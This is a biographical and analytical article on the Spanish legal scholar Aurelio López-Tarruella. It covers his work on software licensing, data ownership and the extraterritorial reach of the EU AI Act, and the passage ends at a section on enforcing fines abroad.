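# Aurelio López-Tarruella Martínez: career and work on technology law

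## Who is Aurelio López-Tarruella, and what is his field?

Aurelio López-Tarruella Martínez is a Spanish legal scholar and catedrático (full professor) of private international law at the University of Alicante. His appointment dates from October 2024 and was published in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (*Resolución de 4 de octubre de 2024, de la Universidad de Alicante*, 2024). For most of his career he has written about software contracts, intellectual property and data. Readers of AI law know him for his later work on how far the EU's AI Act reaches beyond Europe and whether other countries will copy it.

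The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act regulates systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content. Most other systems are subject to almost no duties, and general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT have separate rules.

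### Which court, and which law?

Private international law is the set of rules that decide which country's courts hear a cross-border private dispute, which law applies, and whether one country enforces another's judgment. Despite the name, most of these rules are national or EU law and differ from place to place.

Suppose a firm in Alicante licenses a program from a software company in California. The program can't exchange files with the firm's other software, so the firm's engineers take its code apart to find out how it stores data. The Californian company says the licence forbids this and seeks damages. Before a court can decide who is right, it has to determine whether the case should be heard there or in another country.

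Licences often specify which courts or law apply to a dispute. In *Las licencias de uso de bienes digitales* (2006), López-Tarruella collected clauses from real licences of the time. The licence for the code editor JCreator sent disputes to the Dutch courts, under Dutch law, while the one for Borland's JBuilder chose the law of California. He noted that clauses naming a court generally choose one in the seller's home country. Without a clause, the EU's basic rule is that claimants sue defendants where the defendants live, so the Californian company could sue the Spanish firm in Spain. Whether the Spanish firm could sue the Californian one in Alicante is harder to determine. The EU's rules mostly leave that question to Spanish law, because the defendant comes from a third state, a country outside the EU.

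The court then has to decide which law applies, and it may well be a foreign one. Under the 1980 Rome Convention, the treaty in force when López-Tarruella wrote, the parties to a contract could choose the law themselves. The EU's Rome I Regulation replaced the convention in 2009 and kept that principle. A clause that names California is therefore valid, but it covers only contractual matters, such as payment or liability for defects. Copyright matters, including what a user may do without the owner's permission, follow the law of the country where the user exploits the work, here Spain. One of López-Tarruella's examples is the IBM Public License, which specified the law of New York and "the intellectual property laws of the United States of America". In his view, the reference to US intellectual property law has no effect against a user in Spain.

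This could decide the case for the engineers. The EU's 1991 software directive let users decompile a program, within limits, to make it work with other programs, and it voided any contract term to the contrary. According to López-Tarruella, US courts generally uphold terms in which users give up uses that would otherwise be allowed under fair use, the open-ended American exception to copyright. The same clause may therefore bind an engineer in San Diego but not one in Alicante.

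Consumers get a further protection that companies do not. A Spanish student who downloaded the program for private use would keep the mandatory protection of Spanish consumer law, whatever law the clause specified, if, for instance, the seller had advertised in Spain and the student had ordered from there. López-Tarruella concluded that anyone who sells digital goods abroad has to check the copyright and consumer law of each country they sell in.

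If a Californian court had heard the case and awarded damages, the company still could not have collected the money from the Spanish firm's bank account until a Spanish court recognised the judgment.

Lawyers call the fact that ties a case to a country's law a connecting factor. The defendant's home is one, and the place where the engineers used the program is another. The internet made such factors awkward to apply, because people everywhere can open the same website. For consumer contracts, the test in EU law is whether the trader "directed" its activities to a country, for instance by quoting prices in that country's currency. Merely having a website that people there can open is not enough. López-Tarruella published an article on this test in 2017 in the *Revista Española de Derecho Internacional*. The article appears in the bookseller Torrossa's listing for *Tutela efectiva de la propiedad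 intelectual y forum shopping*.

Public authorities enforce the AI Act, and it does not settle disputes between firms, so it is not private international law. But its drafters also had to deal with products that cross borders easily, and they tied the Act to the EU market and not only to a company's address. A Californian developer that sells an AI system in Spain falls under it. Like López-Tarruella, the private international law specialist Pedro de Miguel Asensio has followed this problem into AI regulation. His *El Reglamento de Servicios Digitales como instrumento de regulación de los sistemas de IA* (2026) discusses the Commission's decision to treat ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries. López-Tarruella was already citing de Miguel Asensio's work on private international law and globalisation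 in 2006.

### Thesis and posts

López-Tarruella took his doctorate at Alicante in 2004 with a thesis on international software contracts in the European Community's private international law, *Contratos internacionales de software en derecho internacional privado comunitario*. The University of Alicante's research portal lists his supervisors as Manuel Desantes Real, an Alicante professor who was then also a vice-president of the European Patent Office, and Javier Carrascosa González, of the University of Murcia. The university's biographies don't give a first degree. The field was still new in 2004, because the Community had gained the power to legislate on private international law only in 1999 and its regulation on jurisdiction had applied only since 2002. The Valencia publisher Tirant lo Blanch published his book on the same subject, *Contratos internacionales de software*, in 2006.

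The 2006 article shows most clearly why software contracts needed a thesis. Reading a printed book doesn't require the author's permission, but installing a program means copying it. Copying is the author's exclusive right, so the user needs a licence. International copyright treaties and EU directives had no rules for such licences, and sellers wrote their own. They set how many machines the buyer could use, disclaimed liability for faults and chose the court, and the buyer could only accept or refuse the terms. Some licences took effect when the buyer tore open the wrapping. López-Tarruella thought general contract law was an inadequate check on these licences because it left rights-holders with too much protection, at the expense of users.

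He was also working on intellectual property outside contracts. *La ley aplicable a la propiedad industrial e intelectual en la Propuesta de Reglamento Roma II* (2005) discusses the draft EU regulation on claims that do not arise from a contract, such as infringement claims. He wrote that scholars had long worried about protecting these rights across borders, but that the question had become more pressing because globalisation and new information technologies had made the rights much easier to exploit abroad.

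In those years he was a *profesor asociado*, which in Spain means a part-time teacher on a temporary contract. He still held that rank in March 2007, the date of the later version of *Las licencias de uso de bienes digitales*. His later English biographies use "Associate Professor" for a different post, *profesor titular*, the lower of the two tenured ranks in Spanish public universities. The publisher's page for *Google and the Law* (2012), a collection he edited, lists him as "Senior Lecturer" in March 2012, which is most likely a British name for the same rank. If so, he won tenure between March 2007 and March 2012.

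According to the undated biography on the University of Alicante's *UA Team* page, he then served as vice-dean of postgraduate studies in the law faculty from 2016 to 2020 and director of the Iberoamerican Chair on Digital Culture and Intellectual Property from 2020 to 2022. A chair in this sense is a programme of research and events, not a professorship, though Spanish uses *cátedra* for both. By April 2024 he was directing another, the MetaverseUA Chair, which the university set up by agreement with Meta. He appeared under that title when CEDRO (2024), the Spanish collecting society for authors and publishers, had him explain how copyright works abroad. He became a full professor (*catedrático*) after directing these two chairs.

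That last step took about four months. The university opened the competition on 28 May 2024, a selection panel proposed him, and the acting rector, Juan Mora Pastor, signed the appointment on 4 October. The Boletín Oficial del Estado published it on 18 October. Online biographies differ on his rank. Stereopsia's lists him as Associate Professor and director of the metaverse programme, while the nearly identical text on the programme's own site lists him as "Professor". Neither is dated, but the first fits the months before October 2024. The university's portal lists him as catedrático in the Department of Philosophy of Law and Private International Law.

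### Teaching, and why Alicante

Alicante, a provincial city, has an unusual number of intellectual property lawyers because the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) has its seat there. The office registers EU trade marks and designs, which are valid in every member state on a single application. Firms elsewhere need people who can deal with it. Chambers' *About Ignacio Temiño*, for example, profiles a lawyer admitted in Madrid who represents clients before the office. The office's seat is also a connecting factor of last resort in EU trade mark cases. When neither side has a home or an establishment in the EU, the claimant must sue in the country where the office sits, and Spain has given such cases to the courts of Alicante.

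The university's best-known programme in the subject is the Magister Lvcentinvs, a master's in intellectual property on which López-Tarruella was teaching by 2006. The programme dates from at least 2001, when a civil law professor at the University of Alicante began helping to coordinate its copyright module. It trains people for practice, and many of its teachers are practitioners. The University of Alicante's list of teachers for the module on plant breeding and quality signs includes the head of trade marks at a law firm and the director of the patent law division at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for intellectual property. Another module covers patents, technology transfer and digital innovation. Dublin Chamber's *César E. Fernández* describes a graduate who handled contracts and litigation over patents, trade marks and domain names at a law firm, then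 took a post at the university advising small European companies on intellectual property.

López-Tarruella also lectures on Alicante's master's in the law of the digital society, which draws on the same people as the Magister. López Richart directed the digital society degree at the time of his University of Alicante biography, and had run the Magister from 2014 to 2017.

His longest connection outside Spain is with Bocconi University in Milan. Biographies give two starting dates, 2007 and 2017, which can both be right because they refer to different courses. The 2007 date is for a module on intellectual property and competition law for students of economics and management, and the 2017 date is for a master's for lawyers in the law of internet technology. Since 2019 he has taught on the master's in intellectual property and new technologies that WIPO runs with the Jagiellonian University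 in Kraków. A CV on the University of Alicante's site, from his years as vice-dean, also lists a visiting professorship at the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru in Lima in 2012–13 and a research fellowship at the Intellectual Property Institute in Tokyo in the 2009 financial year. In 2018 he was a tutor on WIPO's distance course on software licensing, including open source, a subject close to that of his thesis.

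### Practice, consultancy and a blog

He has also practised law. The speaker's profile in *Big Data*, a set of slides for the licensing professionals' association LES España-Portugal, describes him as a lawyer "of counsel" to the firm FJF Legal, meaning that he worked with the firm without being a partner. The slides are undated, but they cite a 2017 Commission paper and he was still vice-dean, so they date from between 2017 and 2020. Biographies from the years when he was working on the metaverse don't mention the firm, so he may have stopped working with it.

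He has consulted mostly on intellectual property policy. In 2011 he advised the European Commission on what an intellectual property chapter would mean in a possible free trade agreement with Vietnam. The EU and Vietnam signed an agreement in 2019. In 2015 he worked for WIPO on a national intellectual property strategy for Peru. In 2018 he and Ana Ramalho reported to the European Parliament on how member states had implemented the 2011 directive that lengthened copyright protection for performers and record producers. The University of Alicante's later biography also lists EUIPO as a client but doesn't name a project.

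López-Tarruella also founded and directed the blog LVCENTINVS. Like the master's programme of the same name, it is named after Lucentum, the Roman town at Alicante. His University of Alicante CV lists the blog's subjects as intellectual property and information technology, while the LES España-Portugal profile lists them as intellectual property and private international law.

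## What has he argued about intellectual property, Google and data?

López-Tarruella wrote his thesis on contracts that software companies drafted themselves because no legislator had provided for their product. His next large subject was Google, whose whole business raised the same difficulty. In 2012 he edited *Google and the Law*, a collection of 13 chapters that appeared while Google was fighting lawsuits over several of its main services. According to the publisher, the book was meant to judge whether the accusations were well founded. It also examined whether legal systems suited a business like Google's or "were conceived for an industrial economy".

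Google Books illustrates that second question. Google had scanned millions of library books so that people could search them, and copyright law treats each scan as a copy that generally needs permission. That rule is workable for a publisher reprinting one novel, but a company indexing a library would first have to find millions of rights-holders. The YouTube dispute was about whether the site was liable for films and songs that its users uploaded without permission. AdWords, Google's advertising service, let companies pay to appear when someone searched for a competitor's brand. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that Google did not itself use a trade mark by selling it as a keyword, but that the advertiser could infringe the mark if users couldn't easily tell whose goods were being advertised.

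The publisher's summary of Lopez-Tarruella's collection suggested that courts in such cases might be adapting the law in ways that would help other knowledge-based businesses, or that Google might simply have gone too far. The chapter on privacy, *Google and personal data protection* (2012), covers two services separately, adverts matched to a person's interests and the street photographs of Street View. It first discusses whether the EU's data protection directive applied to them, then jurisdiction, and then whether Google had a legitimate purpose for the data.

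In 2023 he directed another collection, *Protección y gestión de la propiedad intelectual en el metaverso*, on protecting and managing intellectual property in shared virtual worlds. Contributors included Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis and Vanessa Jiménez Serranía, then at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. Jiménez Serranía's chapter, *Web 3.0, NFTS y Propiedad Intelectual*, is about NFTs, the blockchain tokens that record who holds a digital item.

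The MetaverseUA Chair, which he directed, held its first congress at Alicante in June 2024, with a panel on intellectual property. Two papers in the Chair's *Proceedings of the International Congress* deal with a dispute between the fashion chain Mango and VEGAP, a Spanish collecting society for visual artists. Mango had made NFTs from paintings it owned. Owning a painting doesn't include owning its copyright, and VEGAP sued, but a Barcelona court rejected the claim at first instance in January 2024. Jiménez Serranía also gave a paper, *Competition and IP in virtual worlds* (2024), on how new kinds of digital market strain intellectual property law and the rules on digital services.

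Later that year López-Tarruella and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, a member of the Chair's scientific committee, published the Chair's first research paper, *A European Regulatory Framework for the Metaverse* (2024). A notice at the front discloses that Meta financed the Chair and states that the work was "produced completely independently".

### The case against a new right in machine data

In January 2017 the European Commission suggested a new property right, the "data producer's right", over machine-generated data that don't identify anyone. The owner or long-term lessee of a device would have the right to use its data and authorise others to do so. The Commission hoped that this would clarify the law and bring onto the market data that manufacturers were keeping to themselves. Exceptions would apply, for instance when a public authority needed the data to manage traffic. The Dutch copyright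 scholar Bernt Hugenholtz (2017), in *The "Data Producer's Right"*, thought the idea had come from the German car industry and called it an "unwelcome guest" in intellectual property law.

López-Tarruella came to a similar view in a talk at the Spanish patent office. His slides for LES España-Portugal are undated, but they quote the EU trade secrets directive and not the Spanish act of February 2019 that implemented it, so he most likely gave the talk in 2017 or 2018.

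He began with existing law, under which copyright protects the software that collects and analyses data, and patents can protect the sensors. It is harder to say whether the law protects the data themselves. For example, a farmer might lease a combine harvester from a leasing company for three years. As it works, the harvester records its position, its engine temperature and the moisture of the grain, and sends the readings to the manufacturer's servers. The legal question is whether the manufacturer can stop others from using those readings.

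Copyright in databases is little help, because it covers only an original selection or arrangement, and a log of temperatures has neither. The EU also has a sui generis database right, which protects substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. But López-Tarruella pointed to two judgments, on football fixtures and horse racing, in which the Court of Justice read "obtaining" narrowly, to cover money spent on finding and collecting existing items but not on creating them. So it matters whether the harvester's sensors collect existing information about the grain's moisture or create new data, and lawyers could argue for either.

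Trade secrets law is more promising. It protects secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A single engine temperature reading would hardly qualify, but several seasons of readings from thousands of harvesters might. He stressed, however, that the holder does not get an exclusive right. The law punishes only certain conduct, such as obtaining the secret unlawfully, so a neighbour may measure the same field with other sensors.

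That leaves contracts, the subject he knew best. In 2015 the Court of Justice decided a case between Ryanair and a Dutch price-comparison company that had been taking flight data from the airline's website, against the site's terms of use. The EU's database directive guarantees lawful users certain freedoms that a contract can't remove. The Court held that these guarantees apply only to databases protected by copyright or the sui generis right, so the directive doesn't stop the maker of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract.

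López-Tarruella took the judgment to mean that contracts are a lawful and effective way to protect data where intellectual property rights are not available. He also saw that they can block uses that intellectual property law would have allowed, so the maker of an unprotected database may be freer to impose restrictions than the maker of a protected one. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. If the farmer passes the readings to a mechanic who has signed nothing, the manufacturer can't sue the mechanic for breach. An exclusive right would avoid this problem because it would apply to everyone.

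He tested the proposal by writing it out as a rule, and found problems with almost every term. The rule would give the producer of non-personal data an exclusive right over the use of that data for five years, except in listed cases.

The first was whether the right would cover the signal that the machine records or what the signal means. If it covered only the harvester's file of numbers, a competitor could perhaps avoid it by measuring the field again. But if it covered the fact that the north end of the field is wet, a neighbour would need permission to use something anyone with a probe can find out. He also asked how people would identify the protected data, and whether that would take a register or some kind of digital tag.

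It was also unclear who the "producer" would be. The Commission had named the owner or the long-term user, but the harvester has both. López-Tarruella also raised the case of connected machines. For example, the farmer might plan the harvest by combining the harvester's readings with those from a cooperative's weather station. The proposal gave no way to divide the result between the farmer and the cooperative.

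He asked whether data should be protected by a full exclusive right or only against unlawful conduct, as trade secrets are. The exceptions also needed work. The manufacturer would want access to data from its own machines, and he asked whether research, the general interest and private non-commercial use should also justify exceptions.

His other objections would hold even if the drafting problems were solved. The usual defence of intellectual property is that people create more if they can control the results. He doubted that the right would lead anyone to produce more data, and he questioned whether producing it involved any intellectual effort. His doubt about incentives is well founded in the harvester example, because the machine needs its readings to run properly and would record them whoever owned them.

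The Commission mainly hoped, however, that the new right would increase trade in data. He said there was as yet no market in such data because companies used them in-house. He was not convinced that the right would make the law more certain, and he thought contracts might be enough. He also said an exclusive right could entrench the companies that already held the data in practice. The slides don't explain how, but the right was to be transferable, so a manufacturer in a strong position could make every buyer sign it over as a condition of sale.

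Under the heading "hasty conclusions", he wrote that the right would cause more problems than it solved and that laws favouring access would do more for innovation. EU law already had precedents, requiring car makers to share repair information and banks to open payment accounts to other services. Competition law could also force a dominant company to share data essential for a new product. He also listed paid access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, model contracts, and control of unfair terms between businesses.

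The Commission never turned the data producer's right into a bill. In December 2023 the EU adopted the Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, which covers access to data but leaves ownership aside. Most of it has applied since September 2025. The law firm ECIJA's *Data Act* explains that a "user" is anyone who owns a connected product or has temporary rights to use it under a contract. This includes the farmer and may include the leasing company. According to Garrigues, another law firm, the data holder, usually the manufacturer, must give users their data free of charge in a machine-readable format, and must also send the data to a third party the user chooses, so the farmer can have the engine readings sent to an independent mechanic.

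The Act also settles the argument about sensor data, because the sui generis database right does not apply to data from connected products covered by the Act. Trade secrets are a harder question, which García Vidal (2024) analysed in *El Reglamento de Datos* within weeks of the Act's adoption, as part of a wider conflict between protecting data and letting them circulate. The manufacturer can require confidentiality measures before it hands over readings that reveal a secret, but it can refuse outright only in exceptional cases.

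Much of this is close to what López-Tarruella had wanted. The Act includes fair terms for sharing data with third parties, control of unfair contract terms and model clauses, all of which were on his list. This does not show that he influenced the Act, because he was quoting the idea of paid access on fair terms from the Commission's own 2017 paper. Part of the abandoned right also survives, since a manufacturer may use non-personal readings from a product only under a contract with the user. This gives the farmer a say over the readings that looks a little like a property right, although the manufacturer can probably get the farmer's consent in the small print.

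### The 2021 book

López-Tarruella covered the subject fully in his book *Propiedad intelectual e innovación basada en los datos* (2021), "Intellectual property and data-driven innovation". According to Pedro de Miguel Asensio's 2022 review, its three parts cover what data are, how the law protects them and how others get access to them. López-Tarruella defines data broadly to include all information in digital form, personal or not.

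In the book's part on protection, the options depend on whether a business keeps its data secret or publishes them. A manufacturer that stores harvester readings on its own servers relies on passwords and encryption, and on trade secrets law if those fail. Patents add little, because the book finds only limited scope for protecting data as the product of a patented process. A news site or photo library earns its money by publishing, so it can't rely on secrecy, but copyright and related rights protect much of what it publishes. Contracts and unfair competition law can still protect published data that no such right covers, such as Ryanair's fares.

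De Miguel Asensio reports that López-Tarruella criticised EU law because it risked protecting too much of the information available online, and in particular because it tended to multiply related rights. These rights go to investors and intermediaries as well as performers, and they come on top of the author's copyright. The EU had created another in 2019, for press publishers. The criticism fits his objection to the data producer's right and his view in 2006 that software licences left rights-holders with too much protection.

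On access to data, he adopted the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which the EU already used for publicly funded research data. Because the principle does not specify what is necessary, he applied it separately to data that nobody owns, data under open licences, data that are published but proprietary, and data that companies keep undisclosed. For undisclosed data, he found competition law too limited to secure adequate access. According to de Miguel Asensio, López-Tarruella took this to justify specific duties to share.

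He argued that open licences can create problems of their own in a chapter for Valero Torrijos and Martínez Gutiérrez's *Datos abiertos y reutilización de la información del sector público* (2022), a collection on the reuse of public-sector information. If a city publishes its bus timetables under one licence and the region publishes its train times under another, a developer who wants both in one app has to check that the licences are compatible. He called this a lack of "legal interoperability" and proposed a single open government licence for Spain. He also objected to describing the reuse favoured by the EU's open data directive as "without conditions", because the directive allows conditions.

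In his review of the 2021 book, De Miguel Asensio called it pioneering and rigorous, praised it for going well beyond description, and placed López-Tarruella at the forefront of European scholarship. De Miguel Asensio is a leading specialist and well able to judge the book. But this is only one review, it contains no criticism, and he works in the same small field and country as López-Tarruella.

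The book's analysis of the text and data mining exception, which concerns published but proprietary data, has gained more importance since 2021 than any other part. A computer has to copy articles before it can find patterns in them, and copying needs permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lifts that requirement in two cases. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may copy works to which they have lawful access for scientific research, and a contract can't override this. Anyone else may copy such works for any purpose, including profit, unless the rights-holder has expressly reserved the right. For online material, the reservation has to be machine-readable. A newspaper can therefore prohibit commercial mining of its archive, but it can't prohibit a university that subscribes from mining it for research.

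Companies copy text and images on an enormous scale to train generative AI, and the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2024) noted that whether the second rule covers this copying is in dispute. Romero Romero (2026), in *Minería de textos y datos e inteligencia artificial*, observes that governments and industry did not foresee that the exception would become one of the main points of conflict between copyright and AI. CEDRO's *Entrenar la IAG con obras protegidas sin permiso infringiría la normativa europea* (2024) reports a study that found that the exception does not cover such training, partly because legislators had designed it for another purpose. CEDRO's own members would gain if that were right. The AI Act suggests that the exception does apply. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting the reservations that rights-holders make under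 the 2019 directive, which would make little sense if the exception had nothing to do with training.

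## How did he come to write on AI regulation?

López-Tarruella's main article on the reach of the AI Act, *El futuro Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial y las relaciones con terceros Estados*, came out in June 2023, a year before the EU adopted the Act. He doesn't explain in it how he came to the subject, so his route has to be inferred from his earlier publications, although his footnotes make part of that inference fairly safe. He cites his own 2017 article about traders who direct their activities to a country when he discusses which foreign businesses EU law should cover. He also returns to two Court of Justice judgments that he had commented on in 2019 when he discusses how far an EU rule can reach online. In one, on the right to have search results about oneself removed, the Court limited the duty to searches made from inside the EU. In the other, it held that EU law did not stop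 a national court from ordering a hosting service to remove content worldwide.

His work on data is less closely connected to his writing on AI regulation, since he did not cite his 2021 book and the article is hardly about data. He does describe the AI Act as one of the "European digital laws" that the Commission began to propose in 2020, along with the Data Act and the laws on online platforms. In his account, they all follow the model of the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection regulation. They apply directly in every member state, set strict conditions for offering digital services, and rely on national authorities, which gives people and firms an alternative to the courts. This last feature gave a familiar question in his field a new form, since it was now necessary to know which regulator, as well as which court, could act in a cross-border case.

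LVCENTINVS, the blog he directed, had earlier published a post by Alexia Pato on AI and private international law. The post, which he cites, appeared in July 2021, less than three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

### The MetaverseUA Chair

By May 2023 López-Tarruella was also directing the MetaverseUA Chair, and he signed the article as its director. Meta (2022) had announced the chair in December 2022, naming him as its manager. The chair was one of eight recipients in seven European countries that would share $2.5 million, but Meta did not disclose Alicante's share. The chair announced its agreement with Meta on 5 February 2023, in *Meta reaches an agreement with the University of Alicante* (2023).

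According to the MetaverseUA Chair's *Mission Statement*, Meta Platforms finances the chair, which aims to promote "independent research" on the law and ethics of the metaverse. Its two research questions are whether existing law adequately protects people, including children, in virtual worlds, and whether the law is certain enough for businesses that want to invest in them.

A scientific committee advises the team. Its president is Manuel Desantes, one of López-Tarruella's thesis supervisors, and its members are academics from Spanish, British, Belgian and Polish universities, as well as practitioners. One member, Vagelis Papakonstantinou, had co-written articles on how later EU digital laws imitated the GDPR, and López-Tarruella used those articles in 2023. The committee first met on 10 February 2023 and chose digital identity, data protection and content moderation as its first subjects.

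The MetaverseUA Chair started a webinar series, "Thursdays in the Metaverse", in autumn 2024. By July 2025 it had held a second congress, half of which was about AI and the metaverse. In October 2025 the chair and all seven of Meta's other recipients were among the institutions behind a long joint review of the field, *A multidisciplinary approach to understanding the technology, opportunities, challenges, and implications*. The chair then scheduled a third congress, "Metaverse Reloaded", for 23–24 April 2026. In its *Call for Papers*, it concedes that the metaverse "might be dead for some", but predicts that AI will make virtual worlds more common.

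The chair publishes some safeguards. It describes Meta's money for the wider European research network as an "unrestricted gift". The scientific committee, not Meta, selects the congress papers using published criteria, and the papers then go through peer review. López-Tarruella's 2023 article on the AI Act names no funder. His 2025 article, *Claroscuros del “efecto Bruselas” del Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial*, names a Spanish public research project on digital justice in cross-border cases.

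It is unclear whether he still directs the chair. The chair last called him its director in 2024, when it announced its first research paper. The call for the 2026 congress and the MetaverseUA Chair's *Deadline Extended* (2026), published that February, name no director. His 2025 article lists only his professorship, but this is weak evidence that he has left the role, because the article also omits the blog and research group he listed in 2023.

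### One rule with three uses

Article 2(1) of the AI Act sets out whom the Act covers. The Commission's 2021 proposal had three connecting factors:

- **The market rule** covered providers that placed AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, wherever the provider was established.
- **The location rule** covered deployers "located" in the EU. (The proposal called them "users".)
- **The output rule** covered providers and deployers in a third state if someone used the system's output in the EU.

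López-Tarruella argued that this one provision does different work for businesses, for authorities and for courts.

A business reads the connecting factors in the proposed AI Act in advance to find out whether it has to comply. López-Tarruella thought that a foreign company should not fall under the Act just because people in Europe can open its website. He traced the connecting factors to two older tests with the same purpose: the "directed activities" test in consumer law and the market effects test in competition law.

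Article 2 of the AI Act also determines whether an authority has the power to act. The EU's general rules on jurisdiction don't settle this, because they apply only to courts. Regulators also can't apply foreign law, whereas a Spanish judge may have to decide a contract case under Canadian law. If the AI Act doesn't apply, a Spanish regulator has to drop the matter.

However, Article 2 refers to the EU as a whole and doesn't say which member state's authority should deal with a complaint involving several states. The Commission's proposal gave individuals no right to complain. López-Tarruella criticised this omission and welcomed the European Parliament's plan to let people complain where they lived or worked, or where the breach took place.

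Courts also use Article 2 in contract disputes. Suppose a Spanish company sues its software supplier in Spain because an AI system doesn't meet the Act's requirements, and the contract chooses California law. Normally the court would respect that choice. But some rules are so important to a country's public interests that its courts apply them whatever law governs the contract. Lawyers call these overriding mandatory rules. López-Tarruella had no doubt that the AI Act was one, since its stated aims include protecting health, safety and rights. Article 2 then determines how far the Act overrides the chosen law.

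A judge therefore has to consult the ordinary rules on applicable law and then the AI Act. Tobias Lutzi had proposed an extra rule for the EU's two laws on online platforms to identify the national law that applies. López-Tarruella thought this would make things worse, because every digital law would then need its own rule and judges would have to work out when each rule displaced the general ones.

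After the Act was adopted, Pedro de Miguel Asensio accepted the point about overriding rules and cited López-Tarruella for it. In *Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689 de Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho internacional privado* (2025), he adds that the Act gives victims no right to compensation. They have to sue under the ordinary law of contract, product liability or other civil wrongs, so how courts use Article 2 could matter a good deal to them.

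### A job applicant in Valencia

Some critics had objected that the proposal was extraterritorial, meaning it applied EU law to people or conduct outside the EU. López-Tarruella thought this was a weak objection if it meant only that foreign companies would have to comply. People in Europe need the same protection wherever the provider comes from. If only European firms had to meet the Act's standards, their foreign competitors would have a considerable advantage in the European market.

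He rejected a third justification, that a wide reach stops European firms from moving abroad to escape the rules. He thought a firm might give up on AI, or might leave and stop selling in Europe, and Europe would then lose both the company and its products. Both are possible, and they are reasons to worry about the burden of the rules. But they don't show that a wide reach fails to discourage firms from moving abroad and selling back into the EU.

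His main criticism was that the Act's connecting factors were badly drafted. He argued that firms could not always tell whether the Act covered them, and that it would apply to activities with little connection to Europe.

His main example is an American company that sells an AI system to a Canadian recruitment firm, which uses it to select staff for clients worldwide. If one client is in Valencia and the system ranks applicants for a job there, the ranking is an output used in the EU, so the output rule covers both companies. López-Tarruella thought this was right for the Canadian firm, because it had chosen to do business in Europe. The American company had not made that choice and could not have foreseen where its customer would find clients. To be safe, it would have to monitor what all its customers did with the system, which he called clearly disproportionate.

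Read literally, the location rule covered a professional from outside the EU who used an AI system for work while on holiday in Europe, even if the work had effects only in their home country. It also treated European companies unequally. A Spanish deployer that served only foreign clients had to comply, while a Spanish provider that sold only abroad did not, although their links with the EU were equally strong.

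He proposed to delete the output rule and rewrite the location rule, so that the Act would cover deployers anywhere in the world, but only when the output was used in the EU. He would keep the market rule. The table applies his proposal to a few cases. The literal wording of the 2021 proposal and that of the final Act lead to the same result in all of them.

| Case | Literal wording | His redraft |
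|---|---|---|
| A US provider sells its system to a company in Valencia | Provider covered | Provider covered |
| A US provider's Canadian customer uses the system for a client in Valencia | Both covered | Only the Canadian customer covered |
| A Peruvian consultant on holiday in Alicante uses AI for a client in Lima | Covered | Not covered |
| A Spanish firm uses AI only for clients in Peru | Covered | Not covered |
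| A Spanish provider sells its system only in Peru | Not covered | Not covered |

The redraft is simpler and deals with each of his objections, but it would leave the applicant in Valencia with only the lighter duties of deployers to rely on. The heaviest duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which has to manage risks, check the quality of the data and have the system assessed before it goes on sale. A recruitment firm in Toronto can't do much about data that someone else chose. A European company could even send its recruitment to Canada to avoid the provider's duties, and the Commission had written the output rule to prevent this kind of avoidance.

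### What the EU adopted

The EU kept all three rules. The market rule now also covers general-purpose AI models. The location rule applies to deployers that "have their place of establishment or are located within the Union", so the consultant on holiday is still covered. The output rule still applies where the output "is used in the Union", whether or not the provider could foresee that use. The EU first amended the Act in July 2026, but the first paragraph of *Article 2* still has the same seven categories as the 2024 version. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems used in employment until 2 December 2027, so the recruitment firm has more time to prepare.

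López-Tarruella's main criticisms were therefore not met, but the final Act addressed some smaller ones, though not necessarily because of him. People can now complain to an authority about a breach. Two of Parliament's additions that he had opposed were dropped. One would have extended the Act to places where a member state's law applies under public international law, and he could think of hardly any examples beyond embassies. The other would have banned European companies from exporting systems prohibited in the EU. He had objected that this would hamper European providers abroad and still treat them differently from deployers. He had also found Parliament's clause on affected persons too narrow, and the final version covers all affected persons located in the EU.

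López-Tarruella has not returned to these details at length. In his 2025 article, he called the Act's wide reach justified in most cases and referred readers to de Miguel Asensio, whose article appeared in the same issue of the *Revista Española de Derecho Internacional*.

De Miguel Asensio has similar doubts about the final text. He sees no problem with the market rule, but he questions whether the Act should cover every deployer in the EU, partly because of the effect on European competitiveness. He suggests a flexible reading when the system is deployed only in third countries. He also agrees that applying the output rule to the whole chain may be excessive when the provider could not have foreseen that anyone would use the results in Europe.

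López-Tarruella had cited a 2021 article by de Miguel Asensio in support of that last point, so their agreement on it is not independent. They differ on the remedy. López-Tarruella was writing about a draft and wanted to delete the output rule, while de Miguel Asensio was writing about the adopted law and looked for a narrower reading in its preamble. Under Recital 22, the Act should apply to providers and deployers outside the EU when the output is "intended to be used" in the EU, where the 2021 version had only "used". De Miguel Asensio welcomes the change because it could protect a provider that never intended its output to be used there.

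López-Tarruella had commented on the same phrase in 2023, when Parliament wanted to put it in Article 2. He thought it seemed to widen the Act, because intended use includes cases where nobody has yet used the output in Europe. He expected little practical difference, since companies would normally comply before anyone used the output there.

The phrase doesn't specify whose intention counts, so both readings are possible. If the American provider's intention counts, the provider isn't covered in the recruitment case, but if the Canadian firm's does, the change doesn't help the provider. De Miguel Asensio's reading is fairer to the provider, but it depends on a recital, which can help to interpret an article but can't override it. He would cover providers that offer their services for use in the EU, which is close to the GDPR's test and to the "directed activities" test.

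### Collecting a fine in a third state

Even where the Act clearly applies, an authority may not be able to enforce it. If a European importer or distributor sells the foreign system, the authority can act against that company, which must check that high-risk systems comply. Enforcement is harder against a provider that supplies its system directly over the internet, or against a deployer like the Canadian recruitment firm.

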